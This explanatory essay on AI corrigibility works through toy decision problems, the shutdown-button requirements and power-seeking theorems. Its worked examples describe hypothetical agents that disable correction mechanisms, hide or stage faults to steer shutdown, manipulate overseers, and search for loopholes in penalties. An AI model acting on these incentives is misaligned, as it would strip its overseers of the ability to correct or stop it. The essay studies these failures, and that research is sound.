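# Can a corrigible policy be optimal? Reward maximisation, shutdown and utility indifference

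## Reward maximisation, corrigibility and the shutdown button

An artificial agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, and does nothing to prevent or cause these interventions. AI safety researchers have studied corrigibility since the mid-2010s, mostly with older tools from decision theory and operations research. These tools treat an agent as a maximiser, which scores outcomes and takes whichever action has the highest expected score. A maximiser will usually score less after someone switches it off, almost regardless of what the score measures, so it has a reason to stay on. Whether a maximiser's best way of acting can ever be corrigible is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on choices such as what the score may take into account and how many points a shutdown earns.

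### A machine with three buttons

The usual model of a maximiser that acts over time is the Markov decision process. A chapter of university course notes, MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, introduces it with an old and unreliable machine for cleaning and painting objects. The object inside is always in one of four *states*: dirty, clean, painted or ejected. The agent has three *actions*, one per button: wash, paint and eject. A wash leaves the object clean with probability 0.9 and dirty otherwise. Painting a clean object works with probability 0.8; with probability 0.1 the paint misses and the object stays clean, and with probability 0.1 the machine dumps rusty dust on it and it is dirty again. Painting a dirty object achieves nothing. Ejecting ends the process. Every step also brings a *reward*, which is just a number: 10 for ejecting a painted object, 0 for ejecting any other, and −3 for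 each press of wash or paint. ("Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the object got there.)

A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. Its *value* is the expected total reward from following it, where a reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. One can interpret the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the process stops after each step, so γ = 0.9 means an expected lifetime of ten steps. An *optimal policy* is one whose value no other policy exceeds.

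The course notes leave γ open, and an instructive value to put in is 5/6, an expected lifetime of six steps. A painted object is then worth 10, because the agent ejects it at once. A clean object is worth 4 if the agent paints it:

−3 + 5/6 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 0) = 4

(The 4 and the 0 inside the bracket are the values of ending up with a clean and a dirty object.) Washing a dirty object is worth

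−3 + 5/6 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0) = 0

which is exactly what the agent gets by throwing the dirty object out. So there are two optimal policies here, one that washes dirty objects and one that ejects them, and nothing in the reward favours either. Raise γ to 0.9 and washing is worth about 0.89, so only the washing policy is optimal. Lower it to 0.8 and washing comes to about −0.34, so the agent should eject.

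Ties like this one recur in work on corrigibility. If an agent allows a shutdown only because of a tie, refusing would have been equally optimal.

On the interruption reading, this machine already has a one-in-six chance of stopping after every step. The agent can't do anything about this because none of its three buttons changes that chance, but problems would arise if one of them did.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem delivers

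The reward in that example came with the problem. Why suppose that agents in general have anything of the kind? The standard answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They considered an agent choosing between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and put four conditions (axioms) on its preferences. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), they come to this:

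- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it for the sake of something slightly better.
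- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays so when the agent faces the same chance of the same third thing C alongside each.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms is *VNM-coherent*.

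Utility numbers come from the agent's indifference between options. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4. The preferences fix the relative spacing of the numbers, but not the zero point or the unit. The choice of zero point and unit doesn't matter for a single utility function, but it does when a designer wants to join two together, as a shutdown button requires.

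Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires the axioms. The best-known defence of any of them is the argument for transitivity that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money. The case for completeness is weaker, and many philosophers deny that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options. Many people violate independence when offered pairs of lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, and they don't feel irrational for doing so.

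For corrigibility, the most important feature of the theorem is that it starts from a finite set of outcomes but puts no condition on what an outcome is. An outcome may be a final state of the world, or it may be a *history*, the full sequence of states and actions. Whether an agent counts as coherent can depend on this choice. Suppose someone compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by looks, and ends up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The philosopher John Broome would reply that if the context of the choice really matters to this person, it belongs in the description of the option, and including it removes the circle. This reply works, but the more detail goes into the outcomes, the less behaviour the axioms rule out. With the painting machine, "a painted object" might be a single outcome, or "a painted object, finished after the operator asked the agent to stop"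 might be a separate outcome with a different utility. An agent that distinguishes the two can have preferences about obedience that an agent that doesn't distinguish them can't have.

### Five requirements for a button

The word "corrigibility" got its broad technical meaning from *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper by Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Armstrong, then at Oxford. A corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself.

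They expected most maximisers to fail at this because an agent maximising some utility function U will usually get more U if it goes on maximising U in future. It therefore has an incentive to stop anyone from changing U, even if it fully understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

To have something small enough to calculate with, Soares and colleagues reduced correction to its crudest form, a button that shuts the agent down. The agent takes one action. The programmers then press the button or don't, and the agent sees which. Finally it takes one more action. The programmers have written down two utility functions, one for normal operation, which may well contain mistakes, and one that rewards shutting down safely. (The authors admit that assuming the second is unrealistic, since it is hard to define a safe shutdown for an agent that is halfway through constructing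 a building.) The task is to combine the two into a single utility function U that meets five requirements:

1. When someone presses the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause its pressing.
4. U gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
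5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post that reprints parts of MIRI's online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a simpler alternative, in which a few lines of code swap one goal for the other when the button is pressed. Until the swap happens, the agent is still maximising the old goal, and the swap is a loss by that goal's standards, so an agent able to edit its own code would delete those lines. The single function U is meant to avoid this problem by covering both situations from the start, so that the agent loses nothing by its own standards when the button is pressed.

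Soares and colleagues rejected another obvious fix, which is to keep the normal goal and subtract points for deception, blocking the button and so on. The penalty leaves the incentive for these behaviours in place, so the agent has a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They thought it was a mistake to run such a search at all, even if the programmers expect it to fail.

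Later papers have used the five requirements as a standard. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to alter an agent's goal, restates them almost unchanged and claims to meet all but the one about new agents, for which it needs an extension. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, on the ground that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. That seems right as far as it goes, since an agent that reports its own dangerous fault does raise the chance that someone presses the button. But Soares and colleagues feared an agent that creates the fault because it would gain from being shut down, and the third requirement, which concerns incentives, is aimed at that.

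### More, less, or exactly the same

The requirements not to prevent and not to cause the pressing pull against each other, and a small calculation is enough to see how. Say that a full run is worth 10 to the agent, and that the programmers, left to themselves, press the button half the time. The agent can hide a fault from them, which lowers the chance of a press to 0.1, or stage a fault, which raises it to 0.9. Either trick takes effort and cuts the value of a full run from 10 to 9. The designer still has to choose what shutting down is worth. Here is the agent's expected utility for three choices:

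| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide a fault | Stage a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If running is worth more than shutdown (top row), the agent gains by protecting itself. Hiding the fault yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, compared with 5 for honesty. If running is worth less (middle row), the agent gains by getting itself shut down. Soares and colleagues considered this potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm until the programmers press it. If the two are worth the same, the agent has no motive to prevent shutdown or to cause it.

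The tie needn't be exact as long as interference loses the agent enough reward. With these numbers, the honest action is optimal for any shutdown payoff between 7.75 and 10.25. If interference reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 instead of 1, that range shrinks to roughly 9.78 to 10.03. If it doesn't reduce the reward at all, the range shrinks to the single point 10, where all three actions are equally good and the agent might take any of them. A more capable agent can presumably interfere with less loss of reward, so the designer's margin for error is smallest with the most capable agents, where an error would matter most.

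An agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown stops being indifferent when its prospects change. If they improve, it expects more reward from running and prefers to avoid shutdown, and if they worsen, it prefers to be shut down. Keeping it indifferent requires a compensating payoff that changes with its prospects, an approach called utility indifference.

### Yudkowsky's "anti-natural"

In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed the dangers of advanced AI in a chat with a group of mostly anonymous invitees, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. In a list of points he wasn't sure he should stop to explain, he called corrigibility "anti-natural" in a certain sense. He wrote that it is incredibly hard to find coherent planning behaviour, the kind that goes with a consistent utility function, that makes an agent willing to let somebody else shut it off without giving it an incentive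 to manipulate them into doing so. He described this as the hardest part to explain, and his argument is very compressed. It describes the problems in the top two rows of the table, where fixing one risks causing the other.

MIRI's later writing uses "anti-natural" more broadly. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that corrigibility is anti-natural because solving hard problems consists largely of getting round obstacles, and a programmer's safeguards are obstacles. Unlike the claim about utility functions, this one concerns how minds come to be good at things, and no toy model could settle it. One commenter on the post rejected the whole framework, arguing that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms describe humans, companies and language models poorly, in part because the axioms ignore the resources that computation takes. *Simplifying Corrigibility* makes the milder argument that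 almost everything people want from corrigibility is compatible with ordinary goal-seeking, and that the definition should cover only the absence of resistance to shutdown.

The claim about utility functions, by contrast, can be tested mathematically. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports it with an impossibility result. The result covers a class of decision problems that contain, among other things, an action that switches the agent off for good at zero reward, and an action that permanently replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could ordinarily earn. No single reward function, with the agent maximising its discounted sum, can meet all five requirements in every problem in the class. A designer who faces one particular environment might still find a reward that works in it. An earlier response to Yudkowsky's remark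 started with a single environment, in which an agent has ten steps to act and a human will try to correct it after the first.

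## Testing whether a reward function lets the agent be corrected

Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, set out that environment in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, a November 2021 LessWrong post written under the pen name TurnTrout. Turner had looked for a formal analysis of Yudkowsky's remark and found none. In the environment, humans replace the agent's policy with one of their own, which may send the agent anywhere they like. Shutdown is the special case in which the new policy does nothing.

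### The environment and the test

The agent starts at B, one of three places named A, B and C. At the first step it can go left to A, go right to C, stay put, or take an action named "disable". Disabling stops the humans from ever correcting it, and the agent then moves freely between the three places until the tenth step. After any of the other three actions, the humans correct it by installing a policy that takes it to a place they choose, say A, and from then on the agent's choices make no difference. TurnTrout draws the states after disabling in red and the states after correction in blue. The agent receives a single reward, at the tenth step, for the state it is in then.

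TurnTrout avoids hard questions about how an agent models its own replacement by making an assumption. The agent treats it as a fact about the environment that if the humans correct it, it will follow the new policy from then on. It can therefore predict what a correction would lead to, and it evaluates that outcome using its current reward function.

The agent is *weakly corrigible* to a new policy if at least one of its optimal policies does not disable correction at the first step. It is *strictly corrigible* if none of its optimal policies disables correction.

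To find out which of these holds, one only has to compare two numbers. If the agent disables, it has nine steps left, which is plenty of time to reach any red state, so disabling is worth the highest of the three red rewards. If it does anything else, it ends up in blue A and gets the reward for that. Writing R for the reward, the agent is weakly corrigible to the policy that leads to A exactly when

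R(blue A) ≥ max( R(red A), R(red B), R(red C) )

and strictly corrigible when the left side is greater. The discount factor drops out, because every reward arrives at the same step. For a correction to B or C, put blue B or blue C on the left.

The comparison is between one blue state on the left and the best of three red states on the right, because a correction determines where the agent ends up, while disabling correction lets the agent choose.

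### When the reward depends only on the letter

Suppose the designers care where the agent ends up and not how it got there, so that red A and blue A earn the same, and likewise for B and C. Let A be worth 3, C worth 2 and B worth 1. The test gives:

| The humans would send the agent to | Reward for allowing it | Best reward after disabling | Optimal first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | either |
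| B | 1 | 3 | disable |
| C | 2 | 3 | disable |

This agent allows correction to A, where it was already going, and prevents correction to the other two. Even in the case of A, it would get the same reward by disabling the mechanism and then walking there by itself.

No other choice of rewards does better. The agent is strictly corrigible to A only if R(A) is greater than the maximum of R(A), R(B) and R(C), which is impossible because that maximum is at least R(A). The same is true for B and C. An agent that is free to move can always go where the humans would have sent it, so disabling correction never reduces the reward it can get.

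Weak corrigibility is possible only if the reward is constant. For the agent to tolerate all three corrections, R(A), R(B) and R(C) must each be at least as high as the other two, so all three must be equal. Conversely, if the reward is constant, every policy is optimal, including those that leave the mechanism alone. Such an agent is indifferent to where it ends up, so it has no reason to do anything useful.

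I think a remark TurnTrout later added to the post is central to the example if the designers' purpose is to keep their options open.

If people can correct the agent to go to A, then A was already one of its most preferred places, and the correction gives it no new information. People want corrigible agents because they expect to change their minds about what the agent should do. A designer who can't decide between A and C could set the reward for both to 3 and leave B at 1, and the agent would then tolerate a correction to either. But the two rewards have to match exactly. If A is 3 and C is 2.99, the agent disables the correction mechanism as soon as the humans settle on C. TurnTrout calls such exact balancing unnatural, and it gets harder with more options.

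The term "VNM-incoherent" in the title refers to the same difficulty. When the agent can reach all three places, the designers want it to end up at A if the humans pick A, and at C if they pick C. If the outcomes are places, the first choice implies a preference for A over C, and the second implies the reverse. A single assignment of utilities to places can fit both choices only if A and C have equal utility.

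Commenters on the post discussed a similar argument about a hallway. A switch sets which end the agent should walk to. If someone flips it from right to left and back again, an obedient agent turns round twice and passes the same spot several times. An agent that maximises a fixed score for its position has no reason to return to a spot it left for a higher-scoring one. The commenter who came up with the argument pointed out that it does not rule out an agent whose utility function changes with every correction.

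### When the reward also depends on the colour

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for having accepted correction. If every blue state is worth 2 and every red state 1, the agent is strictly corrigible to all three corrections at once. The reward can also depend on the letters. If the designers add 0.3 for A, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for B, the worst blue state (2.1) is still worth more than the best red one (1.3).

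In a different environment with the same reward, the humans are content with the agent and would leave it alone, but the agent can induce them to correct it, perhaps by faking a fault. Blue still means a correction took place, and red means none did.

| | The agent leaves the humans alone | The agent interferes |
|---|---|---|
| The humans would correct it | corrected: 2 | disables the mechanism: 1 |
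| The humans would not correct it | uncorrected: 1 | induces a correction: 2 |

In the bottom row the agent gains by manipulating the humans. To prevent this, the designers would have to reward the uncorrected ending more than the corrected one, but then the agent in the top row would disable the mechanism. A reward function of this kind assigns each final state a fixed number that doesn't depend on what the humans intend. The environment determines which final states the agent can reach and by what means, but not how the agent ranks them. The agent therefore ranks them the same way in both rows, but good behaviour in the two rows requires opposite rankings.

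A reward function avoids failing in either row only if the best red and blue states are worth the same. Suppose the red states are worth 3, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, as before, and every blue state is worth 3. The agent then gains nothing by disabling the mechanism or inducing a correction, and it still heads for A if nobody corrects it. This is a simple case of utility indifference. It gives only weak corrigibility, because an agent that interferes does equally well.

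The impossibility result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has the same structure, but it relies on an action that rewrites the agent's reward. Here the agent can't change its reward, and two environments are enough to cause the conflict.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* uses a looser standard that does not forbid causing shutdown, so the bottom row would not count as a failure under it. But an agent that prefers blue to red provokes corrections even when nothing is wrong, because corrections earn it more reward.

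One commenter on TurnTrout's post objected instead that the second environment leaves the agent no honest way to do well, because red covers both an agent that sabotaged the mechanism and one that nobody wanted to correct. The commenter proposed a third colour, black, for an agent that has neither disabled anything nor been corrected, and a reward when the agent is corrected that makes black and blue equally good. TurnTrout replied that manipulation would still be weakly optimal, which is right, since black and blue are tied.

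A designer could break the tie by making black worth 3, blue 2 and red 1. This reward function passes in both environments, because the agent chooses blue over red if the humans mean to correct it and black over blue if they don't. It fails in a third environment, where the humans mean to correct the agent but the agent can talk them out of it without touching the mechanism. Doing so ends in black, which has the highest reward, so the agent does it. The designer could add a fourth colour for this trick and a fifth for the next one, but each new colour records more about how the agent reached its final state, and the reward gradually becomes a reward for histories.

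TurnTrout himself was interested in rewards that change with the environment, as they do under attainable utility preservation, a penalty that compares the agent's abilities with what they would have been if it had done nothing. He worded the title cautiously ("can be") because he had proved the result only for this environment. One reader thought "is never" would have been more accurate, but a general proof would have to cover rewards at every step, and TurnTrout doesn't attempt one in the post.

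### Counting the reward functions that pass

Even for a single correction, most reward functions fail. Start with a reward that depends only on the letter. Take three different rewards, say 3, 2 and 1, and assign them to A, B and C in every possible order. There are six ways of doing this. Accepting correction to A is optimal only if A gets the 3, and then there are two ways of assigning the rest, so the share is 2/6, or 1/3. With *n* places there are *n*! orders, of which (*n* − 1)! put A at the top, and the share is 1/*n*. (TurnTrout writes "strictly optimal" for the figure of 1/3. His own proof rules that out, so it has to be "weakly".)

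If the reward also depends on the colour, the agent can reach four endings: blue A, red A, red B and red C. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these endings, and blue A gets the highest reward in six of them, a share of 1/4. With *n* places there are *n* + 1 endings, and the share is 1/(*n* + 1). Acceptance is strict in this case, because blue A has a higher reward than every other ending. With a hundred places, about one reward function in a hundred passes, whether or not the reward depends on the colour.

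The figure of 1/*n* holds only if the rewards are all different. If two of the three places are worth 3 and the other is worth 1, A is among the best places in two orders out of three. If all three are worth the same, the agent accepts every correction. So 1/*n* is not an upper limit on weak corrigibility for every reward function, although the post presents it as one. Ties can only reduce strict corrigibility, so 1/(*n* + 1) is a true upper limit there.

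These shares are for one correction that the humans have already chosen. For the agent to be strictly corrigible to every correction they might choose, every blue state must be worth more than every red one. With three places, 36 of the 720 ways of assigning six different rewards to the six states meet this condition, or one in twenty. With ten places, one in 184,756 does. The reward functions that meet it are exactly those that make the agent seek correction when the humans would rather leave it alone.

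### The general theorem

One can check counts like these by hand only in a tiny environment. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result for finite Markov decision processes in which the reward depends on the state.

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all its permutations, meaning all the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. One action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if in every orbit at least as many permutations favour the first as favour the second. So "most" means at least half, ignoring ties, rather than nearly all.

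Their first theorem about actions has two conditions:

- The options that follow the first action include a copy of the options that follow the second. An option here is a record of how often the agent visits each state under some policy, with later visits discounted. A copy means that one can swap states in pairs so that every option after the second action becomes an option after the first.
- The agent can't reach the states in question from where it is now except by taking one of the two actions, or an action with the same effect.

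If both hold, the first action is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor.

Their running example has two rooms with two inner states each. In the right-hand room the agent can settle in either state. In the left-hand room it can settle in only one, and has to leave the other after each visit. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right better, because the agent can now do everything on the right that it could do on the left, for the same reward. Every reward function that favours the left-hand room is therefore matched by one that favours the right-hand room. Some unmatched reward functions also favour the right-hand room, because they favour the option missing on the left.

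Few environments are symmetrical enough for this at every discount factor. A second theorem needs less symmetry, but it applies to agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited run. Only the states where such an agent eventually settles affect that average. If one set of long-run patterns includes a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the useful patterns outside the two, then for most reward functions it is optimal to end up in the first set.

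Such an agent therefore tends not to settle in any given state if there is another where it could settle. This is harmless for an ordinary state, such as the middle of a room, which a robot can cross many times without staying there forever. But designers often represent shutdown as a state with no way out. An agent can't pass through such a state, so under most reward functions it has to avoid it altogether. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost is waiting to the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns. Under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, going another way is better.

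A corrected agent in TurnTrout's environment, much like one that has been eaten, has only one possible ending, while an agent that disabled the mechanism has three. The theorem guarantees only that at least half the permutations favour disabling, but the count above gave three quarters. The higher figure comes from the scaling law in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, another post from 2021. If one set of policies lets the agent do *n* times as many things as another, the larger set contains an optimal policy for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the permutations of every reward function.

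The post states this informally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it with a swapping argument. They give Pac-Man three endings: the ghost, a cherry or an apple. Suppose these are worth 10, 5 and 0, so dying to the ghost is best. Swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each reward function that favours death therefore yields two that favour survival. No two of these swaps produce the same result, because the best ending shows which swap was made, and undoing that swap recovers the original. So at least twice as many permutations of the rewards favour survival as favour death. In general, if there are *n* such rearrangements, all permissible and with no overlap in their results, the ratio is at least *n* to one. In TurnTrout's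 environment, blue A's reward can be swapped with that of any of the three red states, so *n* is 3 and correction can be strictly optimal in at most a quarter of cases.

"Power" in these titles measures how well placed an agent is to pursue goals in general. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the most reward per step that the agent could go on to collect from it, averaged over many reward functions and leaving out the reward for the state it is already in. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the expected reward of that one state. If the agent can settle in either of two states, the power is 2/3, the expected value of the higher reward. With the three red places in TurnTrout's example, it is 3/4.

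Optimal policies don't necessarily seek power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the others it is a detour.

All these proofs concern permutations of a reward function. The theorems of Turner and colleagues also assume an optimal policy in a finite, fully observable environment. Thorstad objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that counting permutations reveals little about how any particular agent will behave, and Turner has since come to doubt that the results apply much to trained systems.

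### When the correction depends on what the agent does

So far, the humans have sent the agent to the same place no matter what it did first. TurnTrout calls this his most important simplifying assumption. In practice, people decide on a correction after watching the system, so its behaviour affects which one they choose.

The earlier agent, for which A is worth 3, C is worth 2 and B is worth 1 regardless of colour, disabled the mechanism when the humans were set on C. In a variant, the humans take the agent's first move as evidence of what it is good for, and send it to A if it went left, to B if it stayed and to C if it went right. The agent can now go left, accept the correction and collect 3, as much as it could get by disabling the mechanism. If disabling takes even a little effort, going left is the only optimal choice. The agent is then strictly corrigible according to the definition,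 which concerns only the disable action, even though it has steered the correction towards the outcome it values most.

The counts change accordingly. Say that the agent's conduct can lead the humans to any of *k* different corrections. If the reward depends only on the letter and all the rewards are different, accepting correction is optimal whenever the best of the *n* places is among those *k*, which is the case for *k*/*n* of the permutations. If the reward also depends on the colour, the agent compares *k* blue endings with *n* red ones, and the best of them is blue in *k*/(*n* + *k*) of the permutations. For three places:

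| Corrections the agent can bring about | Share that accepts correction, letters only | Share that accepts correction, letters and colours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The table shows that resistance falls as the corrections become more varied, but the agents that stop resisting do so because they have found a correction that serves their original goal and can get the humans to choose it. A designer who tested only for sabotage would mistake this for an improvement. TurnTrout concludes that resistance and manipulation have a common cause. In both cases the agent picks the best ending it can bring about, and whether it blocks the humans or steers them depends on what they respond to.

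Steering is harder to define than sabotage. The agent that goes left may be giving the humans honest evidence that it works well at A, or it may be trying to mislead them, and nothing in the model distinguishes the two. A commenter on the post described a case where manipulation leaves no trace in the final state. A human will change his mind at the second step and correct the agent of his own accord. At the first step, the agent could manipulate him into the same decision and then erase his memory of the manipulation. A corrigible agent would leave him alone, but a reward for the final state gives the agent no reason to, because the final state is the same either way.

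## Deciding what the reward may depend on

A reward that depends on the agent's actions as well as the final state can distinguish an agent that manipulated the human from one that left him alone. Such a reward makes it easy to make a corrigible policy optimal, but unfortunately it makes it just as easy to make any other policy optimal.

### Paying for the right action

Any policy that names one action for each state is optimal if the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it takes the named action and 0 otherwise. No step can give more than 1, and the policy earns 1 at every step, so over an unlimited run it collects the maximum discounted total, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. An agent that departs from the policy *t* steps from now loses γ^t. Any other optimal policy differs from this one only in states the agent never reaches.

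Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use the same construction with rewards of 0 and −1. (A Markovian, or Markov, reward depends only on the present state and action.) They say that if a task just means one policy of this kind, the question of whether a reward can express it is rather trivial.

In TurnTrout's environment, a designer could name "go left" as the right action at B, and the agent would be strictly corrigible. By the same proof, if the designer named "disable", sabotage would be the agent's only optimal first step. A reward that depends only on the letter of the final state could also make sabotage the only optimal first step, but it could not make the agent strictly corrigible.

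The construction works only if the designer already knows the corrigible action in every state. For the painting machine, that means filling in three lines. For an agent that reads email and writes code, it means deciding in advance what a corrigible agent would do in every possible conversation. A designer who could do that might as well install the policy directly. Designers wanted a corrigible agent, however, because they expect to get things wrong.

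The reward also ranks imperfect agents badly. With γ = 0.9, an agent that disables the correction mechanism at the first step and follows the policy from then on collects 9. An agent that never touches the mechanism but presses the wrong paint button at each of the first two steps collects 8.1, so the saboteur scores higher. Skalse and Abate think this kind of failure matters in practice, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so a useful reward must also rank the second-best and third-best policies correctly. A designer can penalise sabotage more than clumsiness, but then has to know how bad every possible mistake is as well as what the right action would have been.

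### The hallway

What the state includes also matters. In the example of the hallway with the switch, from the discussion of TurnTrout's post, an obedient agent in the middle walks right at one time and left at another. No single ranking of places explains both moves, so the state has to include more than the agent's location.

Adding the switch to the state removes the contradiction, because "middle, switch right" and "middle, switch left" are now different states, and the agent may do different things in them. But the reward can still go wrong. Suppose the hallway has five places in a row. The agent is standing at the right-hand end with ten steps left, and someone will flip the switch to the left after the first step unless the agent uses that step to jam it. Here are two rewards that both seem to ask for obedience:

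| Reward | Agent lets the switch flip | Agent jams the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step it begins at the end the switch indicates | 6 | 10 |
| 1 for each step it spends walking towards that end, or waiting there | 10 | 9 |

The first reward depends on the agent's location and the state of the switch. Walking across would earn the agent nothing for four steps, so it jams the switch instead. The second reward uses the construction that rewards the right action. Walking toward the place the switch indicates earns as much as standing there, while jamming isn't rewarded, so the agent would forgo a point by jamming.

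### Final states or whole histories

Koen Holtman, who had written an earlier paper on corrigible agents, thought that TurnTrout's proof worked if an outcome is a final state and failed if it is a whole history. In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Holtman took the proof to show that a utility function which scores only the final state is not always sufficient to make a maximiser corrigible. The designer will often need to score the whole history, perhaps including the actions, and the usual reward in a Markov decision process, which applies at every step, generally allows this. Holtman also doubted that the proof captured Yudkowsky's claim, since the four axioms constrain behaviour so weakly that Yudkowsky must have meant something stronger by coherence.

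In the same discussion, TurnTrout described a utility function, which he credited to another user, that avoids this problem by depending on the agent's history as well as the final state. One can write it as zero for any history in which the agent disables the mechanism, and otherwise as some positive reward for the final state. With A worth 3, C worth 2 and B worth 1, the agent now accepts a correction to B, because that earns it 1 and disabling the mechanism would earn it 0. It is strictly corrigible to all three corrections, and it has no incentive to provoke them because they earn it no bonus.

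TurnTrout wasn't satisfied with this approach. He called it a "hacky prohibition" because it simply picked out the bad action, without accounting for what the humans would otherwise have done. Holtman replied that TurnTrout had in effect proved that one might need hacky prohibitions, because corrigibility is a preference about the methods an agent uses, not the outcomes it reaches.

Holtman is right about the mathematics, and according to the post itself, the usual pressure towards self-preservation disappears in a deterministic environment when utilities range over histories of actions and observations. But TurnTrout's dissatisfaction is easy to justify with the same numbers. Suppose the humans intend to send the agent to C and the agent can talk them into A. The prohibition on disabling doesn't cover persuasion, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2 unless the designer prohibits persuasion as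 well.

### Penalties and the search for gaps

Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties also applies to prohibitions built up in this way. Suppose the agent believes that the programmers meant to give it a different utility function. It gains if they go on thinking that it has the right one. A penalty for deception doesn't remove that gain, so the agent has a reason to look for tricks that the penalty doesn't cover.

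In the earlier table of payoffs, with shutdown worth nothing, honesty was worth 5 to the agent and hiding a fault was worth 8.1. A penalty of 5 for hiding faults reduces the payoff from hiding to 3.1, so the agent does better by being honest. Now suppose there might be another trick, outside the penalty's definition, that is worth 7. Even if the agent gives this only a one in ten chance, it should look for the trick as long as looking reduces its payoff by less than 0.2. Soares and colleagues thought programmers should never set such a search in motion. In their comparison, someone whose toaster design will burn the bread should not add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

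If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.9, the agent can never gain more than 10 by disabling the mechanism, so a penalty above 10 is certain to deter it. A larger penalty doesn't help with actions the designer forgot to forbid, because they carry no penalty at all. Rewarding only the named action avoids this problem, since every other action scores zero whether or not anyone thought of it. This construction still has gaps if the actions are described too coarsely. For example, "Send the weekly report" might cover both an honest report and a misleading one.

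The argument assumes that the agent has something to gain from finding gaps. If running and shutdown were worth the same to the agent, it would have no reason to look for them, which is why Soares and colleagues turned to balancing the payoffs.

### Which sets of policies a reward can single out

Designers seldom have one exact policy in mind and would accept any of several, as long as the agent avoids the rest. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked when a Markov reward can make all the acceptable policies optimal and no others. Skalse and Abate showed that this is possible exactly when the designer can specify a set of permitted actions for each state separately, such that a policy is acceptable if and only if it always chooses from the permitted set.

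"Never disable the correction mechanism" meets this condition. The designer permits every other action in every state and sets a penalty of 1 for disabling the mechanism. The optimal policies are then exactly those that never disable it. These include policies that do nothing, so the designer will want to add a reward for the task, and must then work out how large the penalty has to be.

A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express a rule that makes the right action in one state depend on the action taken in another. For example, designers might want a system with two alternating maintenance windows to accept an update in exactly one of them, no matter which. Two policies are acceptable: accept in the first window and decline in the second, or the reverse. If both are optimal, accepting and declining must both be optimal in each window, so an agent that declines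 every update is also optimal. Abel and colleagues prove their impossibility result with an example of this form. Their more familiar illustration is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

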